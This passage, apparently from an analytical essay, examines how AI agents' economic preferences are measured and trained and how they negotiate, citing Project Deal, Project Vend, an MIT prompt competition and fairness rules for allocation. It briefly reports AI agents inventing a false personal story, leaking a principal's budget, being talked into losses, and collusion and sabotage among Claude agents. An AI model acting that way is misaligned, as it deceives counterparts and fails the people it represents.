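Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in games with several rounds, but lost in both of the simpler settings. Aligned models also did better in the first round of bargaining, winning 61 to 32, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. Base models still led by about five to one when both received identical plain text, so prompt format doesn't explain the result. A prompt describing a selfish player didn't help the aligned models either, and they still lost 100 to 6 in bargaining and price negotiation.

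Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment moves models towards behaviour that people endorse and away from what people do once they have been cheated or built up a reputation. This fits the generosity of many models in dictator games, but the evidence is indirect because the study measured only predictions, and a model may predict that a buyer will retaliate without being inclined to retaliate itself. The study also can't separate the effect of training on example answers from that of training on human judgements, since most aligned models have been trained on both.

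The word "normative" also covers two different standards here. In one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means both players defect, whereas human judges are supposed to reward cooperation. Alignment may teach textbook answers as well as considerate ones. Not every developer's training leads to generosity either, since o3-mini and o4-mini hardly ever cooperated in games where GPT-4o almost always did.

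### Calibration as a loop

A principal who dislikes a model's default preference can calibrate the model, which means adjusting it until its measured preference matches a stated target. The principal first writes the target as a utility function. An investor can provide the information for this function by saying which portfolios she finds equally attractive. If she is indifferent between the 6% and 12% portfolios from the earlier example, her dislike of risk, β, is about 0.0049. Asking her about several pairs would give a more reliable estimate.

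The trainer then generates many menus, calculates what a chooser with that utility function would choose from each, and fine-tunes the model on those choices. Next, the tester estimates the model's preference again, using menus that were not in the training data. If the estimate misses the target, the trainer can change the training data and repeat the process. Each repeat makes the test somewhat less independent, because a trainer who keeps the version with the best score is partly selecting for luck. The final test must therefore use menus that played no part in any earlier decision.

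### Installing an attitude to risk

Buchanan and Foster carried out this loop with Llama 3.1 8B, the least decisive of their twelve models. They trained one version towards a β of 0.0001, which is close to ignoring risk, and another towards 0.0045. For a menu m with options A and B, the target for the gap between the two logits is

Δz* = κ(Δμ − β*ΔR)

Here Δμ is the difference in expected return, ΔR is the difference in σ² + μ², β* is the target attitude to risk, and κ sets how decisive the model should be. The main part of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the average squared error over M menus:

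L = (1/M) × Σ (Δz − Δz*)²

When the safer of the investor's two portfolios is listed first, with β* at 0.0045 and κ at 1, the target gap is −0.45, a slight preference for the riskier one. Based on the published estimates, the untrained model's gap would be about +0.37, with 0.20 from its own caution and 0.17 from its bias towards the first option. The error is 0.82, which adds 0.67 to the sum when squared. Training adjusts the weights to reduce such errors over more than 7,000 menus, most of them also shown in reverse order.

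The full loss also penalises position bias, circular choices and sensitivity to a useless third option. These penalties closely match the consistency tests run afterwards, so the researchers trained the model to pass those tests, although the tests used new menus.

| Measure | Before training | Target β of 0.0001 | Target β of 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered β | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
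| Decisiveness, κ | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Completeness | 0.902 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| Reflexivity | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Monotonicity | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Continuity | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| Independence | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals of the recovered values, but by their own standard errors, neither does. One recovered value is 0.000087 with a standard error of 0.000003, so its interval runs from about 0.000081 to 0.000093, and the target of 0.0001 is 4.3 standard errors away. The other is 0.00456 with a standard error of 0.000017, so its interval runs from about 0.00453 to 0.00459, and the target of 0.0045 is 3.5 standard errors away.

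The misses are statistically clear, so the claim about the intervals is wrong, but the effect on choices is too small for a client to notice. On the investor's menu, a model with the second version's κ would choose the riskier portfolio 58% of the time with a β of exactly 0.0045 and 57% of the time with the recovered β. The first version would choose it more than 99% of the time with either β.

After adjusting for decisiveness, a useless third option moved the trained versions' comparisons by only 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points of return, against about 4.2 before training. The second version's unadjusted independence score was lower than before training, but the model had also become almost 19 times as decisive, which by itself lowers this score. The fall in transitivity is a real drawback, because five of the 120 chains of comparisons ended in a circle.

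Matching β alone would not have achieved this. Earlier versions, trained without most of the extra penalties, came about as close to both targets but scored only 0.587 and 0.355 for independence, so a principal who checked only the recovered β would have accepted them.

The final scores probably overstate the training's success a little. For the nearly risk-neutral version, the researchers trained three models with different target values of κ and reported the results of the best one. The test menus also covered a narrower range of returns and risks than the training menus, so the model never had to apply its preference to unfamiliar amounts. All the published results for the trained versions use the original prompt and an immediate one-letter answer, but the untrained model's dislike of risk depended heavily on the prompt's layout and on whether the model reasoned first. A bank would need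 to know whether training removed that sensitivity before relying on the new setting.

### Training by worked example

The gap-matching method requires access to a model's logits. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which accepts example conversations instead. They made two agents from 400 examples each. One agent was meant to maximise its own expected payoff. The other was meant to be partly Kantian, with the utility

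u = (1 − m) × (payoff given what others are likely to do) + m × (payoff if the other player followed the same strategy)

and a moral weight m of 0.5. Every example was a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, followed by a worked calculation and the best strategy. The researchers gave both agents the average expectations of the human subjects in the original experiment, who thought that others would cooperate 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after cooperation and 11% after defection.

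One sample game pays each player 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other player gets 34. A selfish player moving second always defects, since 90 beats 81 and 38 beats 34. When moving first, she expects the other player to cooperate 28% of the time if she cooperates and 11% of the time if she defects. Her expected payoff is 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting, so she cooperates. If both players followed this strategy, the first mover would earn 34 and the second 90, an average of 62. If both also cooperated in response to cooperation, each would earn 81. The Kantian agent gives that comparison half the weight, which is enough to make it cooperate when the first mover does.

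For most examples, the researchers chose payoffs at which the target agent would act differently from an altruist or someone who dislikes inequality. Otherwise the model could have learned ordinary kindness from the Kantian examples. They then had both agents play the three games they had used to measure GPT-4o and estimated the parameters again.

| Parameter | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested agent (target) | Kantian agent (target) |
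|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | 0.04 | −0.03 (0) | −0.01 (0) |
| Guilt | 0.61 | 0.22 (0) | 0.44 (0) |
| Moral weight | 0.05 | 0.17 (0) | 0.41 (0.5) |
| Noise | 1.8 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

Training succeeded most clearly with the Kantian agent's moral weight, which moved about 79% of the way to its target. The self-interested agent's guilt moved 64% of the way and ended close to the human subjects' 0.24, so training made this agent more like an average person than a purely selfish one. That agent's moral weight moved in the wrong direction. The researchers suggest that moral weight is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to behave much as it does, or that the training set was too small.

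### What did not carry over

Along with its goal, the self-interested agent seems to have learned from its examples to cooperate when it moved first. It did so every time, even when its own stated expectations made this a bad choice. In one game, those expectations implied an average payoff of about 28 for cooperating and about 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that they included too many examples in which cooperating first was the right answer. The training answers also contained step-by-step reasoning. The test games, run under the same conditions as before, limited replies to 20 characters, so the agent had no room to repeat the calculation it had been shown.

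In the other two games, the agent's choices were further from the target. A selfish player who receives someone's investment should keep everything, but the agent returned money 55% of the time. In the ultimatum game, a selfish player accepts any offer that pays more than refusing. The agent accepted all the mildest unequal splits but refused all the harshest, even though refusing left it with less. Untrained GPT-4o had accepted 54% of the harshest offers.

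The Kantian agent responded to payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas untrained GPT-4o hardly did. It usually returned cooperation, but did so only 32% of the time in a game where mutual cooperation paid 45 each and one player exploiting the other paid the two an average of 50. According to the researchers, a Kantian should propose the unequal split in the ultimatum game and accept any offer, but the trained agent always proposed an equal split and accepted only about half of the unequal offers.

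Lu and colleagues also set pairs of agents to compete as sellers for 300 rounds. If each seller tried to maximize only its own profit in a single round, the price would be 1.47. A monopolist controlling both would charge 1.93. One prompt focused on long-run profit, and the other on how undercutting a rival increases sales. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds.

| Pair of sellers | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt stressing undercutting | Difference |
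|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o agents | 1.84 | 1.53 | 0.31 |
| Two self-interested agents | 1.73 | 1.48 | 0.25 |
| Two Kantian agents | 1.64 | 1.44 | 0.20 |

Both kinds of training reduced prices and made them less sensitive to the prompt. But the prompt still had a large effect, and switching it changed the Kantian agents' price by about as much as Kantian training had changed the price under the profit prompt. Each combination had only three runs, and the rounds within a run depend on one another, so the smaller differences could be chance.

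The researchers describe the Kantian agents' low prices as consistent with their moral preference, but the utility function used in training implies higher prices. It includes the agent's own profit but not customers' gains, and the price that both sellers would want everyone to charge is the monopoly price. With equal weights on the function's two parts, the price in a single round would be about 1.71, but the agents charged 1.44. The lower price may be good for customers, and the model may have picked up a general association between morality and low prices.

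Answers about self-driving cars raise similar doubts. All three models said that a car should always sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, so this question could not distinguish them. When asked how willing it was to buy a car that saves the most lives, the self-interested agent averaged 87.5 out of 100 if the other passenger was a co-worker and 20 if it was a relative. The spread of its answers about a relative implies that it answered 100 in about a fifth of the sessions and 0 in the rest. The Kantian agent stayed near 66 in both cases.

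The answers about a car that protects its passengers at all costs count against interpreting that as greater concern for one's own family. A selfish passenger should want such a car, but the self-interested agent gave it 0 with a relative on board and about 1 with a co-worker, both lower than untrained GPT-4o's scores. Training made the two agents differ, but in this setting the difference did not follow from their utility functions.

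Some effects spread to tasks unrelated to the games. Lu and colleagues report better scores on tests of social bias, needless refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules. Accuracy on short factual questions hardly changed. Nothing in a prisoner's dilemma explains these improvements, and training on a different narrow set of examples could have unwelcome effects that are just as hard to foresee. These four tests would not reveal, for example, whether a bike seller's agent had become less willing to mention a worn latch.

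### Long reasoning and contrary instructions

Most of these experiments tested quick answers. The pricing game came closest to extended work because each agent kept a written plan and notes and saw up to 100 rounds of history. The trained agents still differed at the end. This is some evidence that a trained preference can persist through repeated decisions, but it doesn't show what happens when a model reasons at length about a single choice or spends a hundred messages arguing with a buyer.

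It is also unclear how well a trained preference holds up against a contrary prompt. The agent should still follow new instructions from the seller, but not from the buyer. The pricing prompts came from the operator, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents would make that distinction. A tester should send the same contrary request once as the seller and once as the buyer. Ideally, the agent's behavior would change substantially only when the request comes from the seller.

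Both experiments started from models released in 2024. Newer models may have different defaults and respond differently to the same examples, so these effect sizes are a poor guide to how much the same training would change a current system.

### Choosing between a prompt and training

A prompt is probably enough for the bike seller. Her target is personal, she may change it tomorrow, and she can state the essentials in a sentence or two. She or the operator can check that the agent follows the instruction by running a few trial sales with different offers.

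An organisation should also give prompting a fair trial before paying for training. Lu and colleagues found that prompts describing a selfish or Kantian agent worked poorly, but those prompts contained no utility function, weights or decision procedure. The fine-tuned agents had learned from 400 worked solutions, so a prompt with the formula and several solved cases would have been a closer comparison. The researchers regard such prompts as hard-coding a rule instead of giving the model a preference, but an operator has little reason to mind if the model makes the right choices.

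If the target is a formula and every option comes with reliable numbers, ordinary software can calculate the best choice exactly. A bank doesn't need a language model to compute μ − βR, though it may want one to discuss the result with a client. Training makes more sense when the model has to judge options described in words, the organisation wants the same trade-off across many similar decisions, and a carefully tested prompt still fails. Buchanan and Foster trained their two versions in only about 0.9 and 2.5 hours, so a bank could maintain a separate version for each of a few risk categories.

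The training cases should closely resemble the real decisions, including their wording and the amount of reasoning the model will do. The failures in the ultimatum game show that even a small change of game can make a trained agent depart from its target. When the operator moves to a new model, it has to repeat both the training and the tests, whereas a prompt can be copied over and only needs retesting.

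## Negotiating on someone's behalf

A seller who steers her agent with a prompt should give it a reservation price, a target price, a concession rate and limits on what it may disclose, because the model's default preferences will determine whatever she leaves out. An instruction such as "Be tough" leaves most of the decisions in a negotiation to those defaults.

The reservation price is the lowest price the seller would accept. It depends on what she can do without a deal, so if a repair shop will pay $40 for the parts, her agent should refuse anything lower. The aspiration is the price she hopes for, which usually determines how high the agent opens. The concession rate is how quickly the agent moves from its opening price towards the reservation price. Disclosure limits govern what the agent may tell the buyer. It should mention the worn latch but not the repair shop's $40 offer, because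 a buyer who knows about that offer has little reason to offer $60.

### What an early compromise costs

Suppose the buyer would pay up to $80, the price of a similar bike elsewhere. Any price between $40 and $80 leaves both people better off than no deal, so they are bargaining over a surplus of $40. Neither agent knows the other side's limit. The seller's agent asks for $80, and the buyer's agent offers $30.

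An agent with a default preference for splitting the difference proposes $55 straight away, and the buyer accepts. At that price, the seller gets only $15 of the $40 surplus. The price looks fair because it is halfway between the two opening prices, but the midpoint between the two limits is $60. A more patient agent would lower its price in small steps and see how much the buyer raises their offer.

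| Round | Seller's price | Buyer's offer | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $30 | $55.00 |
| 2 | $76 | $45 | $60.50 |
| 3 | $73 | $55 | $64.00 |
| 4 | $71 | $61 | $66.00 |

If the agent splits the difference in round four, the price is $66 and the seller gets $26 of the surplus, so the early compromise cost her $11. Each dollar that either side concedes before the split moves the final price 50 cents in the other side's favor. The buyer conceded $31 and the seller's agent $9, so the midpoint rose by half the difference, or $11. Against a stubborn buyer who also conceded only $9, the midpoint in round four would still be $55.

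Waiting also gives the buyer time to find another bike. If he leaves, the seller gets the shop's $40 and no surplus. If q is the chance that he leaves, waiting is worthwhile when her expected surplus, $26 × (1 − q), is more than the $15 she would get by settling early, so q must be below about 42%. The threshold is lower if she needs the sale more. If the shop offered only $10, her surplus would be $45 at the early price and $56 at the later one, so she would want to settle early once q passed about 20%. An agent needs to know her reservation price to make this judgement.

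A habit of splitting the difference also encourages low offers. A buyer who noticed it could open at $10 instead of $30 and get the bike for $45.

In Project Deal, the office market run by Anthropic, a buyer's agent announced that it had up to $100 for the right folding bike before anyone had offered one. The seller's agent asked $75 for a broken one. The buyer's agent suggested that they "meet in the middle at $55", although it had made no earlier offer, and $55 would be the middle only if it had bid $35. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference at $65, and they agreed on that price. The buyer's agent had revealed its principal's budget, but the seller's agent made no use of it. A broken bike may not have been worth $100 to this buyer, but the seller's agent never held out for $75 to see whether he would pay it.

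When a negotiation covers several issues, meeting halfway on each can leave both sides worse off than trading one issue for another. Suppose a landlord and a tenant must agree on a moving date and the length of the lease. The tenant values her preferred date at 80 points and her preferred length at 20, while the landlord values his at 20 and 80. If they compromise on both issues and each gets half the points, each ends up with 50, whereas each would get 80 if the tenant got her date and the landlord got his length. Negotiation researchers call such an exchange log-rolling, and an agent that splits every issue equally will miss it.

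Sometimes an accommodating agent gives money away without any real negotiation. In Project Vend, an earlier Anthropic experiment, a modified Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. Anthropic reports that employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. A reservation price equal to the cost of the goods would have prevented the losses on the cubes, but not the missed sale. Anthropic changed both the model and its instructions for the second phase, so comparing the two phases can't show how much each change mattered.

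These habits probably come in part from training that rewards agreeable replies. Some sellers would gladly give up $11 for goodwill, but the agent can't tell whether it is working for one of them unless the seller says so.

### Unequal agents in Project Deal

For Project Deal, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The answers went into the agents' system prompts. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

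Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once with the same participants. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants didn't know about this comparison until the end. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then exchanged the goods.

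Participants completed about two more deals when they had Opus than when they had Haiku. Opus sold 44 items in one mixed market that Haiku sold in the other, and got $3.64 more for them on average. In a second analysis, which compared prices for the same item across all 782 deals in the four markets, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Together, these figures imply that an item would cost about $5 more when only the seller had Opus than when only the buyer did. The average price was $20.05.

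Anthropic also reports that items cost $24.18 on average when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimated for the same item, so the two groups of deals probably involved different goods. The $2.45 estimate is a better guide to what a weak agent costs a buyer.

Much of the advantage seems to come from a model's opening price. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed for it. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. The sale prices differed by $30, but the asking prices already differed by $20. Finding several buyers may have helped Opus as much as its haggling skill, and Anthropic warns that its estimates could overstate the effect on bargaining if Opus found better opportunities.

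The participants barely noticed the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions can also average out near the middle, but the participants' satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the models either. This is understandable, because a used ruby has no standard price, and someone who sells one for $35 doesn't normally see the sale at $65.

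Anthropic showed participants what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results. This split is compatible with chance, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent. If the true rate of preferring Opus were 17 in 28, a sample of this size would fail to reach statistical significance about five times out of six.

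### The effect of aggressive instructions

Claude read the interviews to identify participants who wanted an aggressive agent. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sales or prices. The table compares these results with the effect of having Opus. The 95% intervals in brackets are approximations based on the estimates and p-values Anthropic published.

| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
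|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (−0.2 to +13.5) | +5.2 points (−7.7 to +18.1) |
| Price a seller gets | +$2.68 (+$0.30 to +$5.10) | +$0.95 (−$0.80 to +$2.70) |
| Price a buyer pays | −$2.45 (−$4.40 to −$0.50) | +$0.56 (−$3.30 to +$4.50) |

The intervals are too wide to establish Anthropic's conclusion that the model mattered much more than the instructions. Aggressive instructions might have saved buyers $3.30 on an item, which is more than the estimated saving from Opus. People also chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the people who asked for aggressive agents may have differed from the others in ways that affected their prices.

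They certainly differed in what they asked for their goods. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more on average, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Anthropic adjusts for asking prices, which removes most of the $6 and leaves the $0.95 in the table. (Its footnote describes the outcome as a fraction of the gap between the asking and minimum prices, which makes the dollar figure hard to interpret.)

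The adjustment is right if these people simply owned better things. But if aggressive sellers get more money partly by setting high asking prices, the adjustment removes part of the effect that Anthropic wanted to measure. A researcher could test this by randomly raising some sellers' asking prices by a fifth and leaving the rest of their instructions alone.

The agents could follow a style. One participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent spoke that way in every market. As with personas in the dictator game, changing how an agent speaks does not necessarily change its choices.

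### Swapping books

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), used no money. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor. The participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents represented them. Afterwards, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

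According to the French technology site Clubic, 201 employees took part. Half the agents were told to be "ruthless", and the other half also had to try to ensure everyone went home with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Yet a ruthless agent scored only 0.02 points more than a cooperative one, while an agent running on Opus scored 0.12 points more than one running on Haiku.

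The instructions thus clearly changed what the agents did but had only a small effect on what they got. The experiment compared two attitudes towards other people, and both groups of agents had carefully written instructions. It therefore didn't test a good brief against a poor one, and doesn't support Clubic's inference that a user gains more from choosing a powerful model than from taking care over instructions.

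The score also measures what the participants wanted only indirectly. Clubic says it came from a ranking by Claude, and Anthropic reports that the agents' rankings agreed with the participants' own on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If that rate holds for the pairs agents swap, then out of 100 swaps for a book the agent ranks higher, 61 would give the participant a book they prefer and 39 a book they like less. That is a net gain of 22 good swaps per 100, so a lead in Claude's scoring could be worth much less to the participants than it appears.

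Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their principals, and less because of how they traded. In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well but didn't know he had that snowboard, and a stronger model given the same interview could easily have made the same purchase.

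### What one office can show

Project Deal is good evidence that a stronger model brought in more money in that market, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and compared results for the same people and items. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the advantage elsewhere. The median item cost $12, and the extra $2.68 that Opus earned as a seller was about 13% of the average price. The experiment gives no reason to expect the same percentage on a $50,000 contract, where it would amount to roughly $6,700. In the dictator and ultimatum games that Polachek and colleagues ran, some models' offers changed considerably with the stakes.

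The participants were volunteers who knew the product unusually well, and most presumably wanted to stay on good terms with the colleagues whose agents they faced. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Companies that deploy agents for profit would have stronger reasons to exploit a weak counterpart.

All the agents also belonged to one model family, Anthropic's Claude, and Opus and Haiku may share many defaults. Some agents seemed to treat their shared family as a bond. One buyer's agent said its user had let it buy something as a gift to itself, and asked for 19 ping-pong balls at $3. The seller's agent expressed delight that they would go to "a fellow Claude". A seller might get a very different price from another company's agent, which neither of Anthropic's experiments tested.

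### Same instructions, different models

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun, Pei and colleagues compared models from several developers by having one model sell real consumer products to another, including electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent knew the wholesale and retail prices and had instructions to maximise profit. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its own budget, and had instructions to bring the price down. The German technology magazine t3n describes the experiment in *Preisverhandlungen mit KI-Agent*.

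OpenAI's o3 got the best results overall, followed by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the study, earned the least as a seller and spent the most as a buyer. Larger models also got better deals than smaller ones from the same family. These results make it less likely that the gap in Project Deal was specific to Claude, although every model in the study is now well over a year old.

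Some models were much better at selling than buying, or the reverse. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 were particularly good sellers, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 lagged overall but did better as a buyer. A company that has tested a model only on purchasing should therefore test it on selling before letting it sell.

Some agents made a good profit on each sale but often failed to reach a deal, while others closed more sales at lower margins. t3n reports that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 struck the best balance. The bike seller faces the same trade-off when her agent waits for a fourth round. If her instructions don't say which she prefers, the model's developer has in effect made the choice for her.

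Like Anthropic's experiments, the study suggests that people with better agents could take money from people with worse ones. Pei told t3n that financial outcomes could depend less on a person's negotiating skill than on the strength of their AI agent. Hancheng Cao, a researcher not involved in the study, cautioned that simulations may not capture the complexity of real negotiations or user behaviour.

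Consumers have already begun to use such representatives. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, the newsletter One Useful Thing describes how Meta's personal agent Muse noticed that the author's airline credit was about to expire and, when he asked, contacted the airline to request an extension. Clubic reports that personal agents in the United States also negotiate bills with customer-service departments, and that OpenAI limits its version, dots, to two of its paid subscriptions. Michelle Vaccaro, a negotiation researcher at Harvard Business School, sees an opportunity for people who never had the time or money to hire a negotiator, but warns that if well-off people get the best agents first, their advantages will grow.

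### Same model, different instructions

The largest study kept the model fixed and varied the prompts instead. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition organised at MIT in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated over a chair, a lease and a job offer, and each one faced all the others. The paper reports over 120,000 negotiations, while Clubic reports that Vaccaro has analysed more than 180,000 in total.

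Before the final, the researchers used results from a preliminary round to simulate competitions of different sizes. With 100 to 200 negotiations per agent, the same prompt typically won at least 95% of the simulated competitions. One prompt therefore consistently outperformed others using the same model, which suggests that instructions matter.

The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and checked a subset of the scores by hand. They also measured dominance. Agents with warmer prompts reached agreement more often, and their counterparts rated the experience more highly. In the negotiations over a lease or a job, which involved several issues, warm agents also earned more points overall. But in completed deals alone, warm agents claimed less for themselves and dominant agents claimed more.

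A warm agent therefore gained by avoiding failed negotiations but lost a little on each deal it made. Whether this suits the seller depends on how much she loses when a negotiation fails. A more dominant agent may suit her if three other buyers are waiting, since she loses little when one walks away, but she probably wants the warm agent if she has to sell before moving abroad on Friday.

These results are correlations. Participants chose how warm to make their prompts, and those who stressed empathy may also have prepared better or written clearer instructions, which the analysis does not account for. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might stay friendly while conceding less.

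The counterparts giving the ratings were also AI agents. Vaccaro and colleagues compared these ratings with those of people who had negotiated against the agents being rated and found a correlation of 0.54. Ratings from AI counterparts can therefore give a rough idea of how an agent comes across, but a business that cares about its reputation with human customers should ask some of them to rate the agent.

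### Do instructions matter?

The studies seem at first to contradict one another. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions made no significant difference to prices, whereas prompts determined who won the MIT competition. Anthropic also notes a tension between its finding and the experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which agents' results varied with the demographic characteristics and prompting strategies of the people instructing them.

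Part of the disagreement comes from what each team varied. Zhu and colleagues gave different models the same kind of instructions, while Vaccaro and colleagues gave the same model different instructions, so each study could detect only the effect of what it varied. Anthropic varied both, but the difference between its most capable and smallest models was much larger than the difference between the two tones of voice it tested. The instructions might have mattered more than the model if Anthropic had compared two neighbouring versions of Opus, and detailed negotiation plans with one-line requests. These experiments therefore don't show whether models or instructions matter more in general.

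Most participants in Project Deal instructed their agents through a short interview and could not revise what they had said. The MIT competitors could run trial negotiations, see how their agents performed and rewrite their prompts over several days. The winner combined an established method of preparing for negotiations with techniques specific to AI. Telling an agent to "negotiate hard", by contrast, gives it no reservation price and no rule for how fast to concede.

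The evidence fits the idea that the information a model is given matters more than the negotiating style it is told to use, although nobody has tested this directly. Instructions about style had little measurable effect on prices in Anthropic's market, while higher asking prices went along with higher sale prices. The main weakness of the book swap was missing information about the principals. The bike seller would probably gain more from spending five minutes on her limits, her alternatives and what the buyer might want than from choosing between "friendly" and "ruthless". She would still want a capable model, because a weak one may open too low or overlook competing buyers whatever she writes.

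Imas, Lee and Misra found that people differ in how well they instruct agents, so giving everyone the same model won't give everyone the same outcome. A marketplace could reduce this inequality by asking sellers for a minimum price, a deadline and their alternative if no deal is reached, instead of leaving them to write a prompt from scratch.

### When agents fail to agree

An agent can also cost its principal money by failing to reach a deal. Zhu and colleagues found that agents sometimes negotiated at length without result, and sometimes broke off early despite instructions to press for the best price. Even the most capable models in the study made these mistakes. A seller whose agent walks away from a buyer offering $58 loses as much surplus as one whose agent sells at her reservation price.

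Newer models still have difficulty dealing with an independent counterpart. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. It says that agents work well together when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and result, but currently struggle when they have to treat each other as lasting peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Negotiation puts agents in the second situation, because they need to cooperate enough to reach an agreement while each remains loyal to a different person.

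A counterpart may also try to manipulate the agent in ways that wouldn't work on a human. According to Clubic, one of the most effective agents in the MIT competition got opposing agents to reveal private information. The safest disclosure limit therefore doesn't rely on the model's discretion. An operator might keep the reservation price in separate software that reports only whether an offer is acceptable, since the agent can't reveal a price it was never given. A persistent buyer could still discover the limit by making many offers, which is another reason to cap the number of rounds.

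### Before letting an agent bargain

The seller, or the marketplace acting for her, should first ask the agent to state its brief in its own words: the lowest price, the target, the deadline, what it may disclose and what it believes she would do without a deal. This takes a minute and would catch many misunderstandings before they cost money. A buyer's agent should also state what the buyer already owns.

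Trial negotiations should include several kinds of counterpart. A stubborn buyer will show whether the agent keeps conceding when it gets nothing in return, and a buyer who opens at $5 will show whether it splits the difference however low the offer. Another should ask directly for the seller's lowest price. At least some counterparts should run on a model from a different developer. The tester should also repeat the trials with a different reservation price, because an agent that settles at the same figure whether the seller's limit is $10 or $40 isn't using that limit.

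The results have to include failed negotiations. Suppose one agent reaches a deal in 90% of trials, with an average surplus of $15 for the seller, and another does so in 60%, with an average of $26. Counting failures as zero, the first is worth $13.50 per attempt and the second $15.60. The second is only about 16% better per attempt, although its average surplus per completed deal is 73% higher. A seller who can't easily find another buyer might reasonably choose the first. The MIT competition suggests that a tester may need 100 or more negotiations to rank similar agents reliably, which is practical with simulated buyers.

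An operator can run the same sales through a stronger model from time to time and see how much more it gets. If the difference is larger than the stronger model's extra cost, the operator's customers are losing money, probably without knowing it. Asking users whether they are satisfied won't replace this comparison, given how little the participants in Project Deal noticed.

The tester should also read some of the transcripts, since an agent may get a good price by saying something false. One agent in Anthropic's market claimed to have been busy moving into a new home while it was arranging a day out with a colleague's dog. Anthropic suspects that it was imitating a person chatting online. The claim was harmless, but an agent that makes up a house move could also make up a rival bidder or a recent service for the bike.

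Finally, the principal has to decide which deals the agent may close alone. The agents in Project Deal never asked for approval, and Anthropic says this does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents. For a $60 bike, the seller might let the agent accept anything above $55 but have it ask her about lower offers. The agent should also come back to her after a set number of rounds, with the buyer's last offer and its own last price, so she can decide whether to split the difference.

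## Allocating scarce goods among other people

An agent that hands out donated furniture, hospital beds or housing needs to apply the same rule of fairness to everyone, whereas a seller's agent should take the seller's side. "Fair" can mean several things, and these meanings often conflict.

### Five rules and one small example

Equal shares gives everyone the same quantity. Equitability gives everyone the same value, as each person judges their own bundle, or makes the gap between the best-off and worst-off as small as possible. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. Rawlsian maximin makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Under the total-welfare rule, the best allocation is the one whose bundles have the highest total value to their owners.

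Suppose a charity has a bike, a desk, a radio and $5 to share among three people, who value the goods as follows.

| | Bike | Desk | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $45 | $30 | $25 |
| Ben | $35 | $40 | $25 |
| Cara | $50 | $5 | $45 |

| Rule | Ana gets | Ben gets | Cara gets | Worth to Ana, Ben and Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Bike, a third of the money | Desk, a third of the money | Radio, a third of the money | $46.67, $41.67, $46.67 |
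| Equitability, maximin | Bike | Desk, $5 | Radio | $45, $45, $45 |
| Envy-freeness | Bike | Desk | Radio, $5 | $45, $40, $50 |
| Total welfare | $5 | Desk | Bike, radio | $5, $40, $95 |

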